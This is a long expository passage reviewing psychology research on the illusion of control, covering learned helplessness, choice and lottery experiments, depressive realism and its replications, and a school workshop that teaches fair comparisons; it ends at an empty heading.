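Someone who acts every time and someone who has given up are both *exploiting*, which means doing what seems best given their present beliefs. *Exploring* means trying something else in order to learn from it. How many successes a person loses by exploring depends on how well the action works, which they do not yet know. In the example with 50 trials, resting on 25 loses her nothing because she would succeed just as often. If the action had raised her success rate from 50% to 76%, resting on 25 trials would have lost her six or seven successes. The more firmly she believes that the action works, the more successes she will expect to lose by testing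 it.

The test may also be of little use to her if acting has no drawbacks. Learning that the space bar does nothing would not make the flash return any sooner. Always pressing is a sensible way to pursue flashes, and her only mistake is concluding that her presses caused them. The knowledge becomes useful once acting has drawbacks, such as side effects, or keeps her from trying a remedy that works.

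Someone who has given up may lose little by trying a few times compared with what she could gain, since she can keep using a response that works for as long as the situation lasts. But while she does nothing, she learns only how often things turn out well without her action, so she can't discover that trying is worthwhile or correct a false belief about acting.

Hew and Bramley, in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, studied these choices in an online game with three sliders that could influence one another. Players tried to keep one slider within a target range. At each of 30 steps in a round, they could move one of the other two sliders or do nothing. They earned 5 points for each step in the range and lost 1 point for each move. For a player looking only one step ahead, a move was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a reward by more than 0.2.

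The 93 players completed three training rounds and three test rounds. During training, half of the groups had little control, because the links between sliders were weak and unpredictable and the sliders drifted more at random. In the test rounds, everyone had the same high level of control. Players who had trained with little control still made fewer moves than the others, an estimated 4.6 fewer, and the number of moves did not reliably change over the three test rounds. Their initial caution was reasonable, since moves had lost them points and achieved little. But each round had a new arrangement of sliders, so they also had reason to check whether moves now worked better.

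People in the groups with a wider target range earned rewards more easily, but this did not reliably affect how many moves they made. Hew and Bramley contrast this with earlier work in which frequent rewards did more than actual control to prevent helpless behaviour. Whether the frequency of rewards affects how much people act remains an open question, because the width of the range is a crude way to vary rewards, and each player kept the same range throughout, so nobody had to adjust to rewards becoming more or less common.

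Players with the wider range felt more in control. Hew and Bramley then calculated what would have happened at each step if the player had left the sliders alone. Some moves were necessary for the reward that followed, while others were redundant because the reward would have come anyway. Each additional move of either kind was associated with higher ratings of control, by almost the same amount. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and only players with high control made redundant moves during training, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Still, players had no direct way to tell the two kinds of move apart, because in both cases they moved a slider and got a reward.

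## Whether choosing or acting in person adds to the error

Players in Hew and Bramley's game reported more control the more moves they made, even when the reward would have come anyway. This may be because they made the moves themselves, or because each move gave them another chance to see a reward follow a move. Someone who only watched the screen would see the same moves and rewards, so comparing players with observers can separate the two explanations.

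The main explanations predict different beliefs in an observer. Langer treated choosing and taking part as cues to skill, so they should raise a person's confidence even if nothing else changes. The self-esteem explanation depends even more on involvement, because another person's lack of control doesn't threaten the observer's self-esteem and so gives the observer no reason to imagine control. If people instead mistake coincidences for control, an observer who sees the same coincidences should make the same mistake. Acting in person could then matter only because people who act for themselves decide how often to act.

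### Acting compared with watching

Matute and colleagues discuss one of the few early experiments to directly compare people judging the effect of their own behaviour with people judging the effect of a neutral event. The first group had the stronger illusion, but personal involvement may not be the reason. The original researchers did not report how often that group acted. People who want an outcome tend to act often, so this group may have seen more coincidences between their actions and the outcome. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, that alone could have strengthened their belief.

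In two experiments published in 2014, Ion Yarritu, Helena Matute and Miguel Vadillo made sure that people who acted and people who only watched saw the action equally often. In the first, active participants decided which fictitious patients would get a useless drug, while yoked observers watched those same decisions. The two groups developed similar illusions that the drug worked, and their ratings of it depended on how often patients got it.

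Matute's article *The illusion of control: Cognitive bias or self-esteem problem?* describes how the researchers tried to put the active participants' self-esteem at risk in the second experiment. These participants had to help 100 patients recover, and they knew that someone in the next cubicle was watching a copy of their screen. The recovery rate was 80% with or without the drug. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, half of the active participants had seven doses for every ten patients, and the other half had three. Observers gave much the same ratings as the people they watched, and both rated the drug higher when more patients got it.

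Matute suggests that participants with few doses learned that the drug was useless because they had to see what happened without it. But those with plenty of doses still saw about 30 untreated patients, and the split between treated and untreated patients was equally uneven in both groups. The groups differed in how many recoveries they saw after treatment, about 56 with plenty of doses and 24 with few, which again points to coincidences between treatment and recovery as the cause of the illusion.

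A supporter of the self-esteem explanation could object that the participants rated a medicine rather than themselves. A doctor can give an effective drug without being skilled, so a high rating for the drug gives her little credit. Jenkins and Ward's experiment partly addresses this objection, because spectators rated another person's control and their ratings still followed that person's successes. Failing to find a difference also does not rule out a small effect of involvement.

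Involvement may matter more for children. *Children's Perceptions of Control Are Modulated By Personal Involvement* (Moreno Fernandez, Blanco and Matute, 2019) reports that the size of the illusion varied with how involved a child was in the task. The two-sentence conference abstract gives no action rates, so this finding could have the same problem as the early experiment.

Outside the laboratory, involvement probably misleads people mainly by making them act more often. Experiments that show the same evidence to those who act and those who watch also remove this effect. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* (Orgaz, Estévez and Matute, 2013), 100 people could treat as many patients as they liked. Those who gave the medicine more often also rated it higher (a correlation of 0.42), though some may have used it more because they already believed in it.

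Matute and colleagues advise people with a personal stake in something to let a neutral observer help them judge whether it works. Their experiments suggest that neutrality is not enough. A friend who watches someone take a remedy every day sees the same one-sided evidence and will probably reach the same conclusion. She could judge the remedy better if she also looked at people who don't take it.

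### Why people keep tickets they chose

The drug experiments do not test whether choice alone creates false confidence, because a person can choose a lottery ticket without doing anything that looks like causing a win. The best-known evidence that it does is still the high price that Langer's office workers asked for tickets they had picked. But Klusowski and colleagues offer liking and regret as alternative explanations, and these can produce a high price without any false confidence.

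Suppose that 50 people each buy a ticket for $1 and the winner gets $50. A ticket is worth $1 on average. One buyer, who chose her own ticket, knows this but would regret selling it if it won. If the regret would be as bad as losing another $150, she should ask for (50 + 150)/50 = $4. She might add a dollar or two because the ticket shows her favourite player. Someone who was handed a ticket may care less about the player, and may expect less regret because she didn't pick the ticket. The two can therefore ask for very different prices even if they agree about the odds.

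Owning something can also raise the price people ask for it, even if they don't feel lucky. Nichols and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked at a university mug and predicted what they would sell it for if it were theirs. One group predicted $3.73 on average, but asked for $5.40 once they had the mug. Langer's workers all owned their tickets, however, so ownership can explain the difference between those who chose their tickets and those who didn't only if choosing a ticket makes it feel more like one's own.

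Nichols and colleagues had repeated the ticket experiment to study whether people predict what others will do by simulating them in their own minds. Observers who watched a videotape of the procedure did not foresee that choosers would ask for more money. *Choice or No Choice* (1995), by Anton Kühberger and colleagues, reports four failed replications under the same conditions, which cast doubt on the price difference that the observers were supposed to predict.

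Kühberger's group suggested that the price might depend on the figure people started from, how much they dealt with the experimenter in person, or the task that filled the time before the sale. Nichols and colleagues accepted that some of these factors might matter. This weakens the ticket experiment as evidence about control, because none of the three has much to do with a person's chances of winning.

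### Seventeen experiments on choice

Klusowski and colleagues expected a robust effect when they began their tests. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, most of them online. They argued that a result shows an illusion caused by choice only if choosers feel more likely to get what they want than people who did not choose, and the choice itself produces that feeling.

The first seven experiments used lotteries. In one, participants had three of the numbers from one to six and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. The prize was small because earlier work had found the illusion more often when little was at stake. People who picked their own numbers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people who got theirs from the computer. It made no difference whether people picked before the draw or after it, when the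 winning number was fixed but still secret.

In another lottery, people bet an average of 21 cents on their number whether or not they had chosen it. To test whether people imagine control mainly when they can't calculate their chances, the researchers then showed them a spinning roulette wheel, made the odds harder to work out, or kept them unknown. People who chose their number still did not reliably bet more.

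Two experiments used identical-looking chocolates. In the laboratory experiment, participants were told the chocolates might differ in flavour, though all were plain dark chocolate. Those who picked their own expected a satisfaction of 6.03 on a nine-point scale, and those who did not expected 5.94. After eating the chocolate, the two groups rated their satisfaction at 7.11 and 7.00 respectively. Another 152 people could either pick a chocolate or leave it to chance, and 69% left it to chance.

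An insensitive measure would produce the same results, so the researchers checked whether people bet more when choice really helps. In one lottery, all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, and choosers and non-choosers both bet $0.18. In another, the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, and choosers, who could take the best number, bet $0.25 while non-choosers bet $0.20. Choice also raised people's expected satisfaction with a chocolate when labels showed the flavours (7.84 against 6.04), but not reliably when there were no labels (6.37 against 6.19).

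This check shows that bets respond to a large difference in the odds, but perhaps not to a small one. A person who took the best number had a 60% chance of winning instead of an average of 35%, and this 25-point advantage raised bets by only 5 cents. If bets respond in proportion, a false belief that one's chance is 3 points higher would raise them by about half a cent, which is less than the standard error of either average. The bets are therefore better evidence against a strong illusion than against a weak one. Klusowski and colleagues note that even a weak illusion should have pushed most results in the same direction, which did not happen.

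### Beliefs people already held about the boxes

A small effect did appear when the researchers asked for probabilities. Participants saw two, three or four identical-looking boxes, one of which held a dollar. They either picked a box or were given one, then estimated the chance that it held the money. In the last experiment in the table, the researchers also told them that every box was equally likely to hold the dollar.

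| Boxes | Correct answer | Estimate for a chosen box | Estimate for a box they were given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| 3, told of equal chances | 33.3% | 35.7% | 33.7% |

In each experiment, between 76% and 85% of participants gave their own box exactly its fair chance of winning, so a minority produced the differences. The effect disappeared when people only had to say whether their box was more likely, equally likely or less likely to win than the others. Among the choosers, 5% answered "more likely", compared with 7% of the rest.

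Such differences can arise even if choosing doesn't change anyone's estimate. Suppose that, before choosing, a quarter of people believe that one of three boxes has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. People who can choose will take the box they think is most likely, so the average estimate for a chosen box will be 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 33.3 = 37.5%. People who receive a box at random get their favourite only a third of the time, so their average will be 33.3%. The gap of about four points arises entirely because people who choose can pick a box they already overrated.

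Klusowski and colleagues tested whether choosing a box makes people think it is more likely to win, or whether they believed that all along. In their last two experiments, with about 600 people in each, they asked people to estimate every box's chance of winning and looked at the box each person rated highest. Some people gave their estimates before anyone had a box, some after choosing one, and some after receiving one. The estimate for the favourite should be higher after choosing if choosing creates an illusion, but just as high beforehand if people already held the belief.

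The instructions said that the boxes had equal chances, but a third of the people who answered beforehand in one experiment, and about a quarter in the other, gave them unequal chances. Choosing a box did not raise the average estimate for the favourite box in either experiment. In the former, the estimate was 39.9% beforehand, 38.4% after choosing a box and 39.7% after being given one. In the latter, the figures were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%.

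These tests are good evidence that choice did not create the beliefs, but the difference they were meant to explain, between choosing a box and being given one, had almost disappeared by then. In the first of the two experiments, people's estimates for their own boxes averaged 35.6% after choosing and 34.6% after being given one. In the second, the averages were 36.2% and 35.8%. Neither difference was reliable.

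Prior beliefs also don't explain everything in the earlier results. Among people who rated all three boxes in the first three-box experiment, those who had received a box gave it an average estimate of 30.4%. If the computer hands out boxes at random and the estimates must add up to 100%, prior beliefs should cancel out and leave an average close to 33.3%. The shortfall is nearly three standard errors. Perhaps some people distrusted a box they had not picked, but the later three-box experiments did not show this, so the shortfall may have been due to chance.

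Monson and colleagues repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. Some people gave the boxes unequal chances, including 22.0% of those who had chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had been given one and 20.7% of those who did not have one yet. The data were 50 times as likely if choosers and receivers did not differ as if they did. General superstition predicted these beliefs much better than choice did. People who agreed with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny" were more likely to think one box was better than another.

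Clark and Wohl ask whether Klusowski and colleagues have refuted a straw man, since people who play birthdays already think those numbers are special. In that case, as Clark and Wohl say themselves, the belief explains the choice rather than resulting from it. They still defend the idea that people have false beliefs about games of chance, but no longer the idea that choosing produces those beliefs.

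### One choice and many trials

People in the box experiments answered before any box had opened, so they had no coincidences to learn from. If illusory control comes from coincidences, they should have shown no illusion, or only one they already had. The null results therefore count against Langer's claim about choice, but not against the view that people learn from experience to believe they have control when they don't. Monson and colleagues also consider the single round a limitation, and suggest that people may need more time or more engagement before choice affects what they believe.

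Illusions of control still appear in experiments with repeated feedback, including the drug tasks, Yon and colleagues' study of the hand and the dot, and the online replication of the early-wins experiment, *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023).

Gambling machines combine choice with this kind of feedback. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button that stops the reels. The machine settles the result when the reels start to spin, so the button cannot change it, but many players who press the button before a win feel that they caused the win. A player who presses it on every spin never sees a win happen without it.

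Choosing repeatedly does not necessarily make people more confident. Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016), in *Let me take the wheel*, had 78 students play 54 rounds of a card game. Thirteen cards lay face down in a circle, some in a "win" zone and others in a "loss" zone. Students won £1 if the ace was in the win zone and lost £1 if it was in the loss zone. In some rounds the zones were fixed, in others students could rotate them for free, and in the rest they could rotate them for 10 pence.

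Students were more confident when they had moved the zones. Some even paid to move them, although the computer had set the number of wins in advance, so each payment only reduced what they took home. Paying at a loss is stronger evidence of a false belief than a high rating. But the students were also more likely to move the zones when they already felt confident, especially if they had to pay. Someone with a hunch about the ace has a reason to turn the win zone towards it, whereas a hunch is usually no use when the zones are fixed. The higher confidence could therefore have the same source as the higher estimates for chosen boxes.

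Bets are just as hard to interpret when people take part physically. Tobias-Webb and colleagues cite a field study in which craps players bet more on their own throws than on other people's, and a laboratory study with a similar result for throwing a roulette ball. Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009) measured both risk taking and illusory control in an experiment with 100 people, reported in *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game*. Handling the gambling device made people take more risk, but not by making them feel more in control. Giving them a choice between gambles increased illusory control, contrary to what Klusowski and colleagues found, but did not make them take more risk. Craps players may therefore bet more on their own throws just because they find the game more exciting when they throw.

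Researchers could test whether choosing adds to the error once people have feedback by letting participants pick boxes over many rounds, each paired with an observer who sees the same picks and results. They could ask both groups about every box before the first round to learn what people already believed.

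## Whether low mood brings accuracy and whether overrating control pays

Two people can complete the same trials and disagree about how much control they had, and mood may be one reason. According to the theory of *depressive realism*, people with mild depression judge their influence accurately, while people in better spirits overestimate theirs. This conflicts with the idea behind cognitive therapy, a widely used treatment for depression, that depressed people see their situation as worse than it is.

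In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued more broadly that good mental health includes *positive illusions*, or flattering mistakes about oneself, one's future and one's control over events. In their view, overrating control protects people's well-being when they cannot change what is happening to them.

The claim that low mood makes people more accurate and the claim that overrating control is useful support each other, because if depressed people lack the illusion of control, losing it might be part of what makes them depressed. But either claim could be true without the other. Low mood could make people more accurate even if overrating control doesn't benefit people who aren't depressed, and overrating control could be useful even if depressed people do it too.

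### The green light

Alloy and Abramson wanted to test the theory that depressed people underestimate their influence, according to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser*. *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs* (Bujold, Henry and colleagues, 2018) describes the four experiments Alloy and Abramson published in 1979. They divided students into depressed and nondepressed groups by their scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire. Each student then had 40 trials with the button and the green light, and rated her control from 0 to 100.

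In the first experiment, pressing changed the chance of the light by 25, 50 or 75 percentage points. In the second, it made no difference. In the last two, some students gained a little money whenever the light came on and others lost a little. Pressing had no effect on the light in one of these and a moderate effect in the other.

The depressed students gave fairly accurate ratings throughout. Nondepressed students overrated their control when they had none and the light was frequent or earned them money. They underrated it when they did have control but the light cost them money. That pattern looks self-serving, since people would be taking credit for gains and avoiding blame for losses. However, the groups were small, with eight depressed students and eight others in most comparisons.

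When a person has no control, a low rating is correct whatever her reason for giving it. Someone who always doubted her influence would look perceptive in that situation but would underrate her control when her actions worked. To show that depressed people are realistic rather than merely doubtful, researchers have to test them when they have a lot of control.

People with more serious depression do poorly on this test. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), psychiatric patients with major depressive disorder underrated control that they had. They were less likely than others to overrate their control when they had none, but largely because they thought they had received fewer rewards. If frequent success misleads people, someone who remembers less success will be misled less, without any better understanding of how their actions relate to the outcome.

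Allan, Siegel and Hannah (2007) note that how often an outcome occurs has little or no effect on depressed people's ratings of their influence over it. They suggest analysing the difference between depressed and non-depressed people with the methods used to study how people detect faint signals. Low mood could make people less willing to report influence without making them better at detecting it.

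### Long gaps between trials

Alloy and Abramson's trials were about 14 seconds apart. Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgments*, repeated the null contingency with gaps of either 3 or 15 seconds and with a light that came on often or rarely. The two mood groups differed only when the gaps were long and the light came on often. In that condition, only the nondepressed students raised their ratings of control.

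Counting the gaps as occasions with neither an action nor an outcome makes ΔP positive here, as it did with the pinging computer. Byrom (2013), in *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, points out that the nondepressed students were then correct to report control, which the depressed students missed.

The recount has a larger effect when the gap is longer. Suppose a student presses on half of 40 three-second trials and counts every three seconds of waiting as another occasion. A three-second gap then adds one occasion per trial to cell d, and a 15-second gap adds five.

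| Chance of the light with a press and without | ΔP without the gaps | ΔP with 3-second gaps | ΔP with 15-second gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 25% and 25% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 25% and 75% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |

Longer gaps raise ΔP in every row. In the last row, they make an action that prevents the light during trials look like a weak cause of it. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* (Msetfi, Wade and Murphy, 2013) summarizes earlier experiments in which nondepressed people's ratings moved in the same directions. With longer gaps, they tended to claim more control when pressing made no difference or made the outcome more likely, and to see less of a preventive effect when pressing prevented the outcome. Mildly depressed people's ratings either did not change with the length of the gap or changed in the opposite direction.

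The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same result without counting. During a gap, the background is present and nothing happens, so the background loses strength and the action gets more of the credit for later successes. Msetfi and colleagues concluded that depressed people notice the background less. Their accuracy would then be an accidental result of ignoring evidence, which fits more easily with the view that depression distorts thinking.

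However, the recount predicts the direction of the changes better than their size. With a frequent light, it gives a ΔP of 0.50 even for 3-second gaps, yet nondepressed students did not overrate their control when the gaps were short, so they evidently did not count all the waiting time. An experimenter also has a good reason to leave that time out. Students could not press during a gap, so they could not learn from it what would have happened if they had chosen not to press.

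The choice the experimenter offers may also matter. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* reports that the effect appeared only when students had to choose between a response called "pressing" and one called "not pressing". This again suggests that the two groups may differ in how much attention they pay to the times when they don't act.

### The phone experiment

Rachel Msetfi and her colleagues later took the task out of the laboratory, in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*. They had 106 students install an app that sent them 40 alerts over about eight hours of an ordinary day. A student who opened an alert had three seconds to press a button, after which the phone made a sound or stayed silent. The sound came on 25% of trials for some students and 75% for others, whether or not they pressed. Students rated their control after every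 eight trials, from −100 to 100.

Ratings averaged 14.9 among students with few symptoms of depression and 1.2 among the others. If mood had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 21. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The researchers had planned for 152 participants, students missed more than a quarter of the alerts, and the researchers had to estimate about a tenth of the ratings statistically. They also classed anyone who scored above 5 on the Beck inventory as mildly depressed, whereas most earlier studies required a score of 9 or 10.

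The groups had differed in the laboratory only when the outcome was frequent, but on the phone the difference was not reliably larger with frequent sounds. The students also did not count the silence between alerts as evidence. The alerts came about 12 minutes apart, and counting all that time would have given a ΔP close to 0.75 for frequent sounds and 0.25 for rare ones. Perhaps people who are busy with other things do not think of the time between alerts as part of the task.

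The researchers also asked half of the students to think about constant influences on the sound, such as the mobile network, and the other half to think about the places they visited during the day. Frequent sounds raised ratings of control only among those thinking about constant influences. The researchers had predicted this from the idea that people divide credit for an event among its possible causes. The network is there even when the phone stays silent, so it seems like a weak cause, and people give more credit to the button. When people think about a succession of places, they have several other causes to which they can give some of the credit.

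### Replications and meta-analyses

Michael Moore and David Fresco's 2012 meta-analysis combined 75 studies, with 7,305 participants, on many kinds of judgment besides control. Overall, depressed people were slightly more realistic, by 0.07 standard deviations, but they too had a positive bias (0.14, compared with 0.29 in nondepressed people). The effect was 0.15 in studies that had no objective standard of accuracy and only 0.03 in studies that had one. This is a serious problem for the theory that depressed people are more realistic, because without an objective standard, a researcher cannot tell whether the gloomier judgment is more accurate.

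Bujold and colleagues looked only at judgments of contingency, which have an objective standard. In 16 studies with 1,167 participants, depressed people were more accurate by 0.14 standard deviations. If the errors in both groups follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more accurate than a randomly chosen nondepressed one about 54% of the time.

Depressed people's advantage in accuracy depended on how much control people had. It was 0.22 standard deviations when they had none and 0.13 when they had 40% to 60% control. At 75% or 100% control it reversed, and nondepressed people were more accurate by 0.30. Only seven of the 132 comparisons tested such high control, and the reversal itself was not quite reliable, but the advantage was reliably smaller at high control than at lower levels. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if depressed people simply tended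 to doubt their influence.

The length of the gaps made no reliable difference in this analysis, which seems to contradict Msetfi's explanation. But studies with different gap lengths also differ in many other ways, and few had varied the gap within a single experiment. The experiments that did are a better test.

In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce the effect in two larger samples, 246 online workers and 134 students, with a preregistered plan. Participants completed questionnaires on depression and anxiety, then went through 40 rounds, choosing in each whether to press a button before a light bulb or a black box appeared. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, pressing had no effect in two of the three conditions, and the bulb lit up in a quarter of the rounds in one and three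 quarters in the other. In the third condition, participants had some control, and the bulb lit up three quarters of the time after a press.

Depressive symptoms were not associated with greater accuracy in either sample. Among the online workers, people with more symptoms overrated their control, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the researchers suspect anxiety rather than depression explains this. Among the students, symptoms made little difference. Participants also took an intelligence test and estimated their scores, and symptoms were also unrelated to overconfidence about those scores.

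Alloy does not accept this as a direct replication. In an interview quoted by Jordan News, she objects that Dev and her colleagues repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that they measured symptoms before the day of the task, so participants' moods could have changed by the time they did it. They also asked people throughout the task how likely the bulb was to light up if they pressed, whereas she and Abramson had waited until the end. Nondepressed participants also did not show the usual illusion of control, which in her view makes the results hard to interpret.

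The last two objections are the strongest, and they may be connected. Barberia and colleagues found that students who answered questions repeatedly had a weaker illusion than students who answered once. If repeated questions made everyone more accurate, depressed participants had little room to be more accurate than the rest. But this explanation does not account for the online workers with more symptoms who overrated their control. It also makes the effect look fragile, since a few extra questions should not remove a general difference in realism. Alloy herself calls the idea that depressed people perceive the world more accurately "too broad and general a statement" and says that the effect occurs only under certain conditions.

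A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), partly supports her view. It combined 151 samples totalling 33,043 people. Across all kinds of judgment, depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. Realism was more likely in tasks about control or contingency, in complex tasks and in judgments about oneself, while distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression. Studies that did not mention depressive realism found distortion more often. Researchers who know the theory may choose tasks that favour it or report results differently, and either would bias the average for control tasks towards realism.

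These results allow for a small difference between mood groups when people have little or no control, but they do not support the stronger claim that low mood gives people a better sense of how much their actions matter. Behaviour may explain part of any difference, since Blanco and colleagues found that students with more symptoms gave lower ratings mainly because they pressed less.

### Whether exaggeration protects people

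Even a large difference between depressed and nondepressed participants would not show that overrating control protects people's mood. Researchers don't assign participants to be depressed, so a good mood might instead produce the illusion, or something else, such as how active people are, might affect both mood and the illusion.

Some evidence fits the idea that the illusion protects self-esteem. If people exaggerate their control to avoid feeling helpless, they should do so more when somebody is watching, because failing in front of others is more threatening. In the analysis by Bujold and colleagues, nondepressed people were less accurate than depressed people when another person was in the room, but not when they were alone. The difference between the two settings was not quite reliable, and only 12 comparisons came from people tested alone.

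Roy Baumeister proposed in 1989 that people do best with a moderate amount of illusion. In his view, people who see themselves too accurately may never attempt anything ambitious, and so miss successes that confidence would have brought, while people who exaggerate too much make bad decisions and eventually run into evidence against their beliefs. The proposal is plausible but hard to refute unless someone defines "moderate" in advance. If nondepressed people overrate their control by 15 points and feel well, a supporter can say that 15 points is within the best range, but could have said the same of 5 or 30.

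The phone experiment changed how much control people claimed, but its researchers measured mood only before the task, so the results cannot show whether higher ratings made anyone feel better. The researchers still conclude that illusory control is the healthiest kind. In *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism*, Bortolotti and Antrobus review research on whether inaccurate beliefs about oneself help people psychologically, and advise caution about the connection.

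### Persistence when rewards fade

Overrating control could also help people by keeping them at a task they would otherwise abandon too early. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in two randomised experiments on healthy volunteers. They were thinking of patients recovering from strokes, who often stop their exercises well before they have done enough.

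In the first, 70 adults tried to light a bulb by pressing one of two buttons, neither of which had any effect. Over 90 trials, the bulb lit up 70%, 50% or 30% of the time, depending on the group, and people who saw it light up more often rated their control higher. Everyone then did a paid stage in which the bulb lit up half the time. Each success earned 10 cents at first, but the payment shrank to 1 cent as the trials went on. Participants could do up to 200 trials and stop whenever they liked.

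People who had seen the most successes continued for 169 trials on average, the middle group for 159 and the lowest group for 148. People continued for about 12 more trials for every 10-point increase in their rating of control. After the researchers accounted for these ratings, the earlier success rate had no reliable effect of its own. They conclude that feeling in control kept people going.

The link between ratings of control and persistence is correlational, even though it comes from an experiment. The researchers assigned success rates at random, but they could not assign beliefs about control. Among people who saw the same number of successes, those who claimed more control may simply have liked the task more and would have continued longer anyway. The measure of persistence was also coarse, because 48 of the 70 participants completed all 200 trials.

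In the second experiment, 99 men first saw the bulb light up on either 75% or 25% of 120 trials. They then competed against a fictitious opponent. The bulb lit up for the participant half the time, while the opponent's success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Each round cost 2 cents to enter, and a participant could leave at any time with his winnings and carry on playing alone without pay.

Men who had seen frequent successes stayed in the competition for about 18 rounds longer than the other group. They also expected to have about 5 points out of 100 more control than their opponent, while the other group expected no difference. The two groups' ratings of control differed by about 30 points, but individual ratings did not predict how long a man stayed. Earlier success clearly made the men persist, but it may have done so by making them feel competent or enjoy the game more, rather than by convincing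 them that the buttons worked.

The same behaviour had different consequences in the two experiments. In the first, each additional trial could earn money but not lose it, so people who persisted came out ahead. In the second, those who had seen frequent successes finished with about 40 cents less than the others, a difference that was close to statistically significant. Whether overrating control pays depends on whether the task rewards people for continuing. This agrees with Gossner and Steiner's model, in which a false belief does harm only when it leads to a worse choice.

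For stroke patients, continuing usually does help. They have some influence over their recovery but tend to think they have very little. Studer and colleagues therefore recommend raising patients' sense of control only as far as the control they actually have, since inflated expectations could discourage them later. Patients who learn that their exercises work have a reason to do them without believing anything false.

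### Traders and gamblers

In 2003, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues published a study of traders at investment banks in the City of London. They used a computer task to measure how much each trader overrated his control, and found that those who overrated it more tended to perform worse at work. This is evidence against the idea that overrating one's control generally helps people succeed, at least in jobs where they must tell skill from luck and notice when a strategy has stopped working.

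But the study is correlational. The illusion might lead traders to take bad risks, or traders who analyse evidence poorly might do badly both at work and in the computer task. The study also compared only working traders, so it cannot show whether some confidence in one's own influence helps people to enter the profession or to stay in it after losses.

The evidence on gamblers has the same limitation. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, 100 people tried a useless medicine on fictitious patients, who recovered 80% of the time with or without it. Of the participants, 49 had a diagnosis of pathological gambling and 51 were visitors to a psychology website. On average, the gamblers rated the medicine's effectiveness at 71 out of 100 and the website visitors rated it at 57.

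The task did not involve betting, so the difference is not limited to beliefs about cards or slot machines. The gamblers gave the medicine to 63% of patients and the visitors gave it to 60%, so the gamblers did not see many more coincidences. They seem to have drawn a stronger conclusion from much the same evidence, or to have used the scale more generously.

The comparison does not show that the illusion of control made people gamble. People who readily see their own influence in coincidences may be more likely to develop a gambling problem, but years of wins that followed their own bets may also have taught the gamblers to see it. The groups differed in other ways too. All the gamblers were in rehabilitation, and 42 of the 49 were men, compared with 27 of the 51 website visitors.

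## What has made people better judges of their influence

Early attempts to help people who overrate their influence were discouraging. Jenkins and Ward's worked examples made people's ratings depend less on their successes, but the ratings still didn't follow the actual contingency between actions and outcomes. Later researchers have had more success. Some changed how often people act, for example by telling them to act on half the trials. Others changed the information people see or taught them to weigh it differently.

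### A workshop on fair comparisons

The remedy with the most evidence behind it is a school workshop. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tested the first version on 62 teenagers at a technology summer camp. An experimenter attached a small bar of ordinary ferrite to each teenager's wrist and falsely claimed that it improved mental and physical abilities. The teenagers solved mazes while wearing it, with nothing to compare their performance to. They then did physical exercises without the bar before repeating them with it, so practice could make the bar seem to help.

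The experimenter then explained that testing a remedy requires a fair comparison between people who take it and people who don't. If a farmer tries a fertiliser in a rainy place and compares the crop with an unfertilised one in a dry place, the rain may explain the difference. The teenagers discussed what had been wrong with the tests of the bar, and then learned that the bar did nothing. All this took about 80 minutes.

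Half of the teenagers did a drug task before the workshop and half did it after. Each teenager tested two imaginary drugs, with 40 patients per drug. One drug was useless, and 75% of patients recovered with or without it. For the other drug, 75% of patients recovered with it and 12.5% without it, so ΔP was 0.625. The table gives the average ratings out of 100 and adds an imaginary group for comparison.

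| | Useless drug | Effective drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before the workshop | 61.69 | 70.28 | 8.59 |
| Tested after the workshop | 30.55 | 71.81 | 41.26 |
| Imaginary group that takes 31.14 off every rating | 30.55 | 39.14 | 8.59 |
| ΔP × 100 | 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Testing people only with a useless drug can't show whether their judgment has improved. The experimenter had just fooled the teenagers, which might have made them suspicious of everything. If the workshop had done nothing else, they would have rated the useless drug as low as they actually did, and a researcher who tested only that drug would have wrongly concluded that their judgment had improved. But they would also have underrated the effective drug and been no better at telling the two apart. Research on depression had the same problem, because a low rating could reflect either realism or mere doubt.

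The real teenagers passed this test because they halved their rating of the useless drug but also recognised the effective one. Their average rating of 31 for a drug that does nothing was still a large error.

They also gave the useless drug to 56% of patients instead of 75%, and the effective one to 66% instead of 86%. Leaving more patients untreated allows a fair comparison, but when the drug is effective, about five fewer of the 40 imaginary patients would recover.

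Statistically, the change in how often people gave the useless drug explains only a little under half of the drop in their ratings of it. García-Arch and colleagues report that later versions of the workshop, for undergraduates, also weakened the illusion in tasks where students only watched and could not choose who got the drug. For those students, the workshop must have changed how they weighed the evidence.

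### The workshop in forty schools

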